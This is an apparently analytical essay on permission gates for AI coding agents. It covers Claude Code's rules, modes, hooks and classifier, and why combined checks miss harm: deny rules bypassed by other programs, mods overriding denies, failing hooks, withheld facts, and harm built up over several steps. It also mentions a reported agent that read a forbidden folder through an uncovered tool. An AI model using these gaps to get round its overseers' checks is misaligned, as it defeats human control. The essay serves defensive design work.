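Claude Code's permission check in effect returns unknown for some commands. If a command is too complicated to parse, Claude Code asks for approval instead of assuming that the command only reads. It always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters. Even a stray `&&` at the end of a command stops allow rules from applying to it.

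### What a text rule can't guarantee

A command rule compares text, but a program can usually be started in more than one way. A deny rule covers the form the model normally writes, and Anthropic warns that it "isn't a security boundary around the program". File rules are similarly limited. They cover Claude Code's own file tools and the shell commands it recognises, but not every program that might open a file.

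Missing a match does more damage with a deny rule than with an allow rule. An allow rule that misses a harmless command causes a needless prompt, but when a deny rule misses a harmful command, the outcome depends on the remaining rules and settings. This is tolerable if Claude Code asks about unfamiliar commands, because a person still sees the command before it runs. If the company has also allowed all commands, the harmful command runs. Deny rules on command text therefore work better as an addition to a setup that asks by default than as the only protection in one that allows by default.

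Anthropic recommends a sandbox, which the operating system enforces, for limits that must hold however the model words a command. The sandbox still applies if hostile text has led the model to attempt something harmful, but it can't stop harmful actions that its limits allow.

### How one approval becomes a standing rule

When Claude Code asks about a command, the user can often choose "Yes, and don't ask again". For `npm test`, this saves an allow rule for `npm test *`, which also covers the command with any options added. The rule goes into a settings file and applies to every later session in that code repository. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* listed command approvals as permanent and file-edit approvals as lasting until the session ends, and the November documentation keeps this difference.

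When the user approves a line with several commands, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each command that needed approval, up to five rules per line. For example, approving `git status && npm test` saves only a rule for `npm test`, because `git status` didn't need approval. The saved rule then applies to `npm test` regardless of which command comes before it.

A saved approval rule is the opposite of the single-use approvals in Zheng and Yang's design, where any change to the action cancels the approval. A saved rule for `npm test` still applies next month, when the command may run different tests. Saved rules reduce the number of prompts, which gives users who are tired of them a reason to save one. Claude Code offers to save a rule only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow, and the saved rule can't override a deny or ask rule. Users can also list and delete saved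 rules.

### The same unknown in four modes

When no rule matches, the permission mode determines what happens. For example, the mode applies when the agent proposes `npm run migrate`, which changes the structure of an online shop's database, and no rule or hook mentions that command.

In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews the command instead. The "don't ask" mode refuses anything that would need a prompt, and `bypassPermissions` mode runs the command immediately. The table, based on Anthropic's documentation, also shows what happens if the company has written an ask rule for migrations, and what happens to the original command in an unattended overnight script.

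| Mode | No rule matches | An ask rule matches | No rule matches and nobody is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Prompt | Prompt | Refused |
| Auto | Classifier decides | Prompt | Classifier decides |
| Don't ask | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Bypass permissions | **Runs** | Prompt | **Runs** |

The unknown is the same in every row, so a setting determines whether Claude Code fails closed or open. Anthropic recommends bypassing permissions only in isolated environments, such as a container where the agent can't damage the host computer.

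The ask rule still prompts when the user has bypassed permissions, because it records a decision that a person must review the action. A missing rule records no such decision, so a company that wants a person to approve every migration should write an ask rule rather than just leave migrations off the allow list. In an overnight run with permissions bypassed, Claude Code refuses the few calls that would still prompt, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* (September 2026 version).

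Programmers can build their own agents on Claude Code with a toolkit called the Agent SDK. Its list of allowed tools only approves those tools in advance, according to Anthropic, and doesn't block the others. If a programmer lists only the file-reading tool and also bypasses permissions, the agent can still edit files and run commands. To block unlisted tools, the programmer can combine the list with the "don't ask" mode, though calls that never need approval will still run.

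The default mode has also changed. In May 2026, auto mode was a "research preview". By September, it was the starting mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise sessions started in Manual. By late November, it was the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, with some exceptions. A developer on an Enterprise plan who never chose a mode could have been asked to approve the migration in September, but had a classifier decide whether to allow it in November.

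Claude Code does not let allow rules approve commands that it recognises as deleting the user's home folder, the working folder or the root of the file system. In the permissive auto and bypass modes, the terminal still shows a prompt, with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, Claude Code denies the command, so an unattended agent can continue with other work. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code denies further such commands immediately until the user sends a new message. Anthropic cautions that the check can miss some deletions, and recent versions let users turn it off when they bypass permissions.

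### What the classifier decides

In auto mode, Claude Code applies the user's rules first. It then approves most read-only actions and most edits inside the working folder, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that covers all commands. These rules would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier. Narrow rules, such as the one for `npm test`, stay in force.

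The classifier blocks production migrations by default, so it should block the shop's migration if it recognises the command as one. The user can often clear a block by approving the action in the conversation, but they have to name the action and whatever makes it dangerous. The approval normally covers one action.

A user can also tighten the limits with a message such as "don't deploy until I've reviewed this". The classifier treats that as a reason to block, even where the default rules would allow the deployment. Claude Code doesn't save the instruction as a rule, so the limit is lost if Claude Code removes that message when shortening a long conversation to save space. A deny rule still applies after the conversation is shortened.

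Claude Code's own requests to the classifier don't include the contents of files and web pages that the agent has read, so hostile text in those files and pages can't reach the classifier directly. The classifier still receives most of the agent's proposed actions, which such text may have influenced.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. When Claude Code runs in an overnight script with nobody to ask, it refuses the action and the agent carries on.

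### When a hook or the classifier fails

Claude Code has no single policy for checks that fail:

| What fails | Result |
|---|---|
| A hook crashes or times out, under the usual default | Claude Code ignores the hook and applies the remaining rules |
| The same hook, set to block on failure | Refused |
| A hook function in the Agent SDK times out | Refused |
| The classifier returns no usable verdict | Refused |
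| Claude Code can't parse a command in Manual mode | Prompt |
| The classifier can't review a helper agent's finished work | The main agent gets the report with a warning |

Anthropic's *Hooks reference* explains that a hook that returns no decision doesn't approve the call, and a crashed hook has much the same effect. Deny rules still block calls, ask rules still prompt the user, and the mode decides what happens to the remaining calls. In Manual mode, the migration would still trigger a prompt.

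A hook failure is dangerous when nothing else would block the call. Anthropic suggests allowing all commands and using a hook to block a few of them. With this setup, if the hook that blocks migrations crashes, the migration runs. If the hook's file name is mistyped, the hook never starts, so migrations can run from the first day. The user sees an error notice, but only after Claude Code has let the call continue.

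A working hook can still fail to block an action if it follows the usual convention of reporting failure with exit code 1. Claude Code treats exit code 2 as an instruction to block, but normally treats 1 as a fault in the hook. A hook that tries to reject a migration by exiting with 1, and gives no other valid instruction, therefore doesn't stop it.

Since version 2.1.295, companies have been able to set `onFailure` to `block` for hooks that run a command or contact a web service. A crash, a timeout, a missing script or an unreadable answer then stops the call. Anthropic also documents that on Windows, some hooks block when they fail, even without that setting, until someone installs Git Bash. The same configuration can therefore fail closed on one developer's computer and open on another's, unless the company sets the behaviour explicitly.

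The classifier fails closed. If its response is unreadable, or a server-side review returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. It can also deny an action that a hook altered after the server reviewed it. If auto mode isn't available when a session starts, Claude Code uses Manual mode instead.

Refusing a migration is safe, but it doesn't by itself escalate the decision to the user. When the classifier blocks an action as dangerous, Claude Code notifies the user and lists the action so that the user can approve a retry. When the classifier's response is unreadable, Claude Code blocks the action but does neither. The user therefore gets less help with an action that nobody has judged than with one the classifier considered dangerous. Showing the user both kinds of block, with the reason for each, would be more useful.

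### Extensions that can override a deny

The deny-first order has an exception for mods, which are extensions that run their own code inside Claude Code. A mod can answer a permission check after the hooks have run, and its answer may override theirs. The outcome depends on who manages the session:

| Session | A deny rule refuses the call and a mod approves it |
|---|---|
| The company's managed settings are on the computer | Refused by default |
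| The user is logged in on a Team or Enterprise plan | Refused by default |
| Neither applies | **The mod can let it run** |

In the last case, a mod can also approve a call that a hook blocked or that an ask rule would have prompted for. A session that runs on an API key doesn't count as a Team or Enterprise session, even if the developer has such a login stored on the computer. Two sessions with the same rules and mod can therefore give opposite results.

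This breaks the guarantee that adding a component never loosens the combined verdict. Anthropic presumably gives individuals this freedom because they choose both the rules and the mods. But someone who installs a mod for another purpose may not realise it can override a deny rule written months earlier. Companies can keep the guarantee by deploying managed settings and leaving the default in place.

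Sandboxing creates a milder exception for ask rules. When the user turns on the sandbox with its usual settings, a rule that asks before every command no longer prompts for most sandboxed commands, because the sandbox takes the place of the prompt. A rule that names a particular command, such as `git push *`, still prompts.

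## Incomplete constraints: harmful actions that every check allows

A gate can combine its verdicts correctly and still allow an email that should have stayed inside the company. Suppose someone in finance labels the quarterly forecast "public", and a colleague later adds a hidden sheet with everyone's salary. An agent then tries to email the file to the auditor. The auditor's address is on the list of allowed recipients, the label is public, and the agent has sent 3 of its 20 emails. All three checks return allow, and the salaries go out with the forecast because none of the checks opens the file. Every check worked and had the information it needed, so there was no unknown to escalate.

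### What no combining rule can do

Let Aᵢ be the set of actions that check i allows. Under the strictest-verdict rule, the gate allows an action only if every check does, so it allows the intersection of these sets:

A = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ.

Let S be the set of safe actions, meaning those that ought to run without review. The gate has no false allows exactly when the intersection A is a subset of S, so that every harmful action falls outside at least one Aᵢ. If all the checks are working, the gate's coverage is the set of harmful actions that at least one Aᵢ excludes. The forecast with the hidden sheet is in all three sets but not in S.

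A different combining rule wouldn't help. The clean forecast and the one with the salaries both produce allow, allow, allow. A rule that works only from the verdicts, such as a vote, a weighted sum or Kleene's tables, has to treat the two emails alike, so it can hold the harmful one only by holding every email that passes all the checks. Supervaluation fails here too, because no fact that the permission rules mention is missing.

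Adding a check helps only if it examines something the existing checks don't. Ten more checks on the address, the label and the daily count would all allow this file. A program that searches attachments for hidden sheets would catch it, but someone has to anticipate hidden sheets to write that program.

The set A can also grow without anyone loosening a rule. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) shows that if the list of possible actions stays the same, making every rule stricter can only shrink the set of authorised actions. But if the company tightens its email rules and also gives the agent a tool for posting to shared folders, the agent may be able to do more harm than before.

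### Three defects that no gate detected

Besanson tested this limit in the simulated purchasing system. In one run of 10,164 decisions, 1,525 relied on a record with one of eight kinds of deliberate defect. The three gates detected every defect of five kinds, such as outdated records and missing fields. The other three kinds were records with no stated origin and two types of wrong but plausible price. The gates detected none of these 514 defects, which were about a third of the total. That share depends on how many defects of each kind Besanson inserted, so it doesn't predict the share in a real company.

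By definition, a combination of checks detects only what at least one of its members detects, and Besanson calls this general result a tautology. The defects that no gate detected are more informative. Besanson says no gate covers the two price defects, but the results show no detection of missing origins either, although the paper elsewhere lists origin among the things the evidence gate checks. A company should therefore test each check with an example of every fault it believes the check can catch.

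The audit of the same system found no violations in any of 30 runs, but it missed these defects. It reapplied the gates' own rules to the actions that had run, so it could detect only faults that those rules cover.

To estimate how much harm passes every check, someone has to review actions that the gate allowed. If a careful reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen sent emails and finds nothing wrong, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 are harmful. In the earlier example, reviewing an email became worthwhile when 1 in 500 was harmful. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below that level takes about 1,500 emails with no harmful ones among them, which costs $3,000 at $2 per review.

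### Five ways in which rules fall short

The hidden sheet is one kind of gap. The table compares it with four others.

| Gap | Example | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| No rule matches | The agent wants to put the forecast in a shared web folder, but the rules only cover email | Holds or refuses it, if the default is unknown or deny |
| A broad allow matches, and nobody wrote the deny that was needed | Staff may send public files to the auditor, and no rule mentions hidden sheets | **Allows it** |
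| A relevant fact is missing or withheld | The request leaves out that the auditor also works for a competitor | Depends on how the rules treat missing facts |
| Each step is permitted, but the sequence is harmful | The agent sends out the customer list in small pieces | **Allows it**, unless a check covers the whole sequence |
| The action never reaches the gate | The agent runs a mail program of its own | Nothing |

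The VeriWeave tests showed that the strictest-verdict design handles the first gap well. But an action stops counting as unmatched once somebody writes a rule that covers it, and a broad rule can cover thousands of actions its author never considered.

### When nobody wrote the deny

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) includes a settings file for Claude Code that is meant to let the agent work without manual approval and to block all web access. The file allows every shell command but denies the web search and web page tools, three download commands, and access to a few sensitive files. However, a short Python program can also download a web page, and no deny rule covers Python. Allowing only named commands wouldn't by itself make Claude Code ask before running the program, because the file also turns on the sandbox and lets sandboxed commands run without a prompt. Whether the sandbox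 stops the download depends on network settings the file doesn't include.

Vendor guardrail software doesn't remove the problem. *AgentTrust* (2026) notes that one such product compares tool calls with patterns, and that its coverage depends on the policy the user supplies.

Developers often think of the right prohibition but write it where nothing enforces it. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files, which contain instructions for Claude Code's model, and Yan's method identified 870 security rules in them. Only about 4 to 16 per cent of the rules had a matching built-in control, depending on how closely the control had to fit the rule. A developer can turn "Do not run rails credentials" into a deny rule for that command, but "Never commit secrets or tokens" has no equivalent because the built-in controls compare commands and file paths and don't read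 a commit's contents. The email checks miss the salaries for the same reason.

Some of the remaining rules may still be enforceable, because Yan didn't count hooks, and a hook can run a program that scans for secrets. The method also missed about a third of the security rules in files that an annotator read in full. On the other hand, Yan counted a rule as matched if a control existed, even if the developer hadn't switched it on.

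Instructions to the model can still reduce harmful proposals. Yan cites a test in which deleting one sentence about the agent's permitted scope raised the rate of out-of-scope actions from 0 to 17.1 per cent. But enforced and unenforced rules look the same in the file, so a developer who has written "never" gets no sign that they need a separate deny rule.

### Closed-world and open-world readings

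Some gaps come from how a gate treats a missing fact. Under the closed-world assumption, anything not recorded as true counts as false. People read train timetables this way: if no 9:15 train is listed, they conclude that none runs. Under the open-world assumption, a missing record leaves the question open. A patient whose notes don't mention a penicillin allergy may still have one, since perhaps nobody asked.

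For a file that appears on no list, the effect of each reading depends on what the list was for:

| The company keeps a list of | Closed-world reading | Open-world reading |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential files | Not confidential, so **send it** | Unknown, so escalate |
| Files cleared for release | Not cleared, so refuse | Unknown, so escalate |

Default deny treats a list of permissions as complete (a closed-world assumption), so a missing permission only causes a refusal. But if a gate treats a list of prohibitions as complete, it allows any action the list omits, including harmful ones.

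A closed-world reading is accurate if something keeps the list complete. If all mail passes through the gate, an email missing from the gate's log was never sent, so a closed-world reading of the log is accurate. It is rarely accurate for a list of confidential files, because staff create new files all day.

Treating every unrecorded fact as unknown would be safe but impractical. No record establishes that the forecast is free of forged figures, outside the scope of every court order and harmless to every third party, so the gate would escalate everything. The company has to decide, for each fact that a rule uses, whether its absence means false or unknown. Neither choice helps with the hidden sheet, because no rule depends on whether there is one.

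### Facts that the requester leaves out

A missing fact is a bigger problem when the requester can choose what to leave out. *PTaCL* gives the example of a company that lets its employees open a confidential file unless they also work for a competitor. Someone who works for both is denied access if their request names both employers, but allowed if it names only the company. The paper calls this a partial attribute hiding attack.

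PTaCL lets the policy's author make the employer attribute mandatory, so that a request naming no employer fails. This doesn't catch somebody with two employers who names only one, because the attribute is still present.

Crampton and Morisset (2012), in *Towards A Generic Formal Framework for Access Control Systems*, define the property that prevents such attacks. Let q and q′ be two versions of a request, where q contains some or all of the facts in q′. A policy f is monotonic if

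f(q) ≤ f(q′) whenever q ⊆ q′,

where ≤ is the information order, with unknown below both allow and deny. If the full request gets a deny, the shortened one can then get only a deny or an unknown, and never an allow.

Kleene's strong "and" and "or" preserve this property if the basic conditions have it. Crampton and Morisset point out that XACML as a whole doesn't have it. Its deny-overrides algorithm ignores a policy that doesn't apply, so hiding a fact can remove a prohibition and leave the permit in effect.

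Their guarantee also requires each attribute to have at most one value, so it doesn't cover the employee with two employers. If the request lists only the first employer, the condition "works for the competitor" is false rather than unknown, and negating it gives a reason to allow the request. Even a gate that used only the strong tables would wrongly allow it. One remedy is to replace the list of employers with a separate yes-or-no fact for each competitor, though the company must know who its competitors are. If the request then leaves out "works for B", the condition is unknown and the gate escalates.

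Monotonic rules return unknown more often, as Crampton and Morisset acknowledge, so the gate must either ask for more facts or refuse whatever it can't clearly allow. Monotonic rules also restrict which policies a company can write. For example, the rule "allow the email unless the request carries a legal-hold flag" isn't monotonic, because it allows a request without the flag and denies the same request with it. (A legal hold is an order to keep documents for a court case.) The company could instead write "allow the email if the records show no legal hold", which returns unknown when the records are missing. But Crampton and Morisset prove that, apart from trivial cases, no language can guarantee monotonicity and still express every policy.

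Companies that use a more permissive policy language can test their policies with ATRAP, a tool described in *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance*. ATRAP first searches for a request that gains access by withholding information, then for a proof that no such request exists.

The simplest protection is for the gate to collect the facts itself, so that an AI agent under hostile influence can't leave out those that count against its action.

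### A policy that never reaches the gate

The missing item can also be an entire policy. Wang and colleagues describe an action that needs approval from two policies, one that permits it and one that denies it. If the surrounding software gives the policy engine only the one that permits it, the engine correctly evaluates what it received and returns allow, even though the action is forbidden.

A separate list of required policies lets the system detect when one is missing, much as the list of required checks does for a check that fails to load. But if the company's list includes finance and nobody added legal, no program can tell from the list that legal is missing. Wang and colleagues assume the list is complete, which their design can't verify. In their tests with two policy engines, they classified 2 of 144 results under this limitation instead of counting them as passes.

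### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Suppose the company lets the agent include up to 100 customer names in an email, because partners often need a few contacts. Even with a limit of 20 emails a day, the agent can still send out a list of 10,000 customers in five days without breaking a rule.

Armesto and Kolb express the remedy as an extra condition. A sequence of actions a₁, …, aₖ is authorised only if each action is authorised and

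G(a₁, …, aₖ)

also holds, where G is a condition on the sequence as a whole. In their example, an employee may draft payment instructions and may approve payments, but may not do both for the same payment. For the customer list, G could be a limit of 500 names per recipient per month. The gate then needs a count that survives restarts and includes every agent, or two agents could send 500 names each.

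Other sequences have no total to limit. Suppose the agent reads a confidential forecast, types the main figures into a new document and emails the document to the auditor. If the software labels new documents "public", every check allows every step. The gate could treat everything the agent writes after opening a confidential file as confidential. That would stop the leak, but also a thank-you note that the agent wrote later in the same session. The company would have to start a new session for unrelated work, or have a clerk clear the harmless files.

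*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) mentions two tests, TraceSafe and ATBench, that score the complete record of an agent's tool calls and include risks that emerge only across several steps. A gate's task is harder than scoring a complete record, because the gate must decide before the last step has happened.

### Actions that never reach the gate

An agent with the mail password can bypass the gate, as explained earlier, but other routes are easier to overlook. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes a user report of an agent that read a forbidden folder through a tool the deny rule didn't cover. The company has to close such routes, because a rule has no effect on an action the gate never checks.

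### Misclosure

An agent can do a task well and still take an action it shouldn't. Armesto and Kolb call this misclosure. The result would pass a reasonable quality test, but a condition for acting was missing, vague, misread or broken, so nobody can properly approve the result, or the agent wrongly acts on it.

They sort these conditions into four groups. For the auditor's email, the questions would be:

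- **Meaning:** Which quarter's forecast did finance ask for?
- **Evidence:** Is the label current, and does it describe this version of the file?
- **Method:** Must the file go by encrypted email?
- **Authority:** May this employee release it?

The three email checks cover only part of this list. The recipient list concerns authority, the label is evidence, and the sending limit concerns method. No check covers meaning, so the gate would let the agent send the wrong quarter's forecast. The gate also doesn't check whether the label still describes the file, which is why the salaries got out.

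Armesto and Kolb separate misclosure from several similar failures. The examples here apply their categories to the email:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Undersearch: the conditions are clear, but the work is poor | The forecast contains an arithmetic mistake |
| Misclosure: the work is good, but a condition for acting isn't met | The figures are right, but the file's label is out of date |
| Overclosure: the limits are tighter than the policy requires | The agent escalates a draft that it was free to save |
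| Misdelegation: the agent misjudges whose authority it has, or how much | Finance asked for a draft, and the agent sends it |
| Contract conflict: two conditions contradict each other | The audit rules require a document that the privacy rules forbid the agent to open |
| Premature internalisation: a routine becomes automatic too early | The agent keeps following last year's approval procedure |

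The distinction matters because a better model, or more time to think, may fix the arithmetic but won't supply an approval that nobody gave.

*Toward a Science of Intent* reports no experiments, but it proposes a test that would be useful for a permission gate. The tester changes one condition at a time while keeping the request looking normal. For example, the tester could make the label a year old, add a hidden sheet, or have the request come from an employee who may only prepare drafts. If a change that should stop the email leaves every verdict the same, no check reads the changed condition. The test finds only the gaps that the tester thinks to look for.

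### Narrower permissions and positive evidence

The gate can't detect every harmful action, but it can permit fewer actions. The company could let staff send only files from the audit folder, and only to the auditor, instead of any public file to any partner. The hidden sheet might still get through, but the gate would block files outside that folder that contain the same mistake.

Suppose the broad rule covers 300 emails a day and the narrow one covers 240. The other 60 go to review, which costs $120 a day at $2 each. If a leak costs $1,000 and the reviewer is always right, the narrow rule pays for itself when it prevents at least one leak every eight days or so. Somebody also has to update the narrow rule whenever a new partner or folder appears.

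The company can also require positive evidence, such as a record that someone has opened the file and cleared it for release. This requirement holds back every file that nobody has examined, including those with dangers that whoever wrote the deny rules didn't think of. The clearance should name the exact version of the file, or the colleague could add the salaries after finance had cleared it.

This remedy causes needless reviews whenever evidence is missing for a harmless reason. It also depends on a thorough examination, because a clerk who doesn't look for hidden sheets will still clear this file.

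### Detectors of unfamiliar actions

A detector compares a proposed action with earlier ones, or uses a trained model to judge it, and returns unknown if something looks wrong. It can catch harms that no written rule describes. For instance, it could flag the agent's first email to a new country or an attachment ten times the usual size.

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check an agent's tool calls before they run. The training data paired records with the same history, one ending in a safe action and the other in an unsafe one, so the model had to learn what made the last step dangerous. On two sets of test attacks, the guard reduced the attacks' average success rate by 77.3 per cent, and the agents' task performance fell by only 2.8 points.

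This is a large improvement with little downside, but it doesn't stop every attack. If 30 per cent of attacks would succeed without the guard, a reduction of that size means about 7 per cent still succeed. An attacker with ten independent attempts would then have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

A detector that flags unfamiliar actions can also miss harmful ones. The email with the salaries looks just like last quarter's email to the same auditor, so the detector might pass it with high confidence. Sending only low-confidence cases to a person doesn't solve this. In the earlier test, the model that sorted software tools made most of its mistakes confidently. An ordinary first email to a new customer, though harmless, may look unfamiliar.

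The benefit can be small when harm is rare. Suppose the company sends 1,000 emails a day, and 1 in 10,000 is harmful and passes every other check. A detector that flags 2 per cent of all emails adds 20 reviews a day, which cost $400 over ten days. Without the detector, one harmful email would go out in that time on average. Catching half of such emails would save an average of $500, but catching only a third would save about $333, less than the reviews cost.

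### Limiting the damage whatever the verdict

All of these remedies make a false allow less likely, while a sandbox reduces the harm from one that occurs. *AgentTrust* describes sandboxes as necessary but separate from the gate's verdicts, because they restrict where an action can run regardless of the verdict.

The mail equivalent is an account that can send only to the audit firm's domain. The salaries would then reach an auditor with a professional duty of confidentiality, not a stranger. The company could also give the agent copies of only the files the task requires, so the agent couldn't access most of the company's confidential data.

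Containment can also reduce the number of reviews. If the restricted account cuts the cost of a leak from $1,000 to $100, a $2 review becomes worthwhile when the chance of harm reaches 1 in 50, rather than 1 in 500. The company can then let many doubtful emails go out without review.

A sandbox has to leave open the routes that the agent needs for its work. An agent that is allowed to email the auditor can send the wrong file, and a sandbox that prevented this would also prevent the task.

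### When strict gates lead to broader permissions

One objection to a strict gate is that if it stops people too often, they will write broader allow rules, and the set A will grow until the gate protects very little.

The design of some products adds to the pressure. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a broad deny rule can't carry exceptions for narrower allow rules. A developer who needs one blocked cloud command may therefore delete the whole deny rule, then allow all cloud commands to avoid prompts. The settings file in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* also shows that people write very broad allows to avoid manual approval. Neither source compares users of strict and lenient gates, so it is unclear how much strictness contributes to these broad allows.

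Even a large effect wouldn't justify replacing the strictest-verdict rule with a vote. A vote would let some denied actions through, and it wouldn't supply the missing rules and facts that cause most needless prompts. The strictest-verdict rule also limits the harm from a careless allow. If an employee permits email to every partner, the recipient check will pass more addresses, but the classification check will still refuse confidential files. The broad rule is dangerous where no other check covers the harm, as with the hidden sheet.

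Some broad permissions are still sensible. If fewer than 1 in 500 of the emails a rule would let through without review are harmful, reviewing them costs more than it saves. The company should estimate that rate from a sample before adding the rule, because the employee requesting it has mostly seen unnecessary prompts.

Making narrow rules as easy to write as broad ones also helps. When a clerk has approved the same kind of email ten times, the gate could propose a rule limited to that recipient and folder, with an expiry date. Someone other than the person waiting for the email should approve any broader rule.
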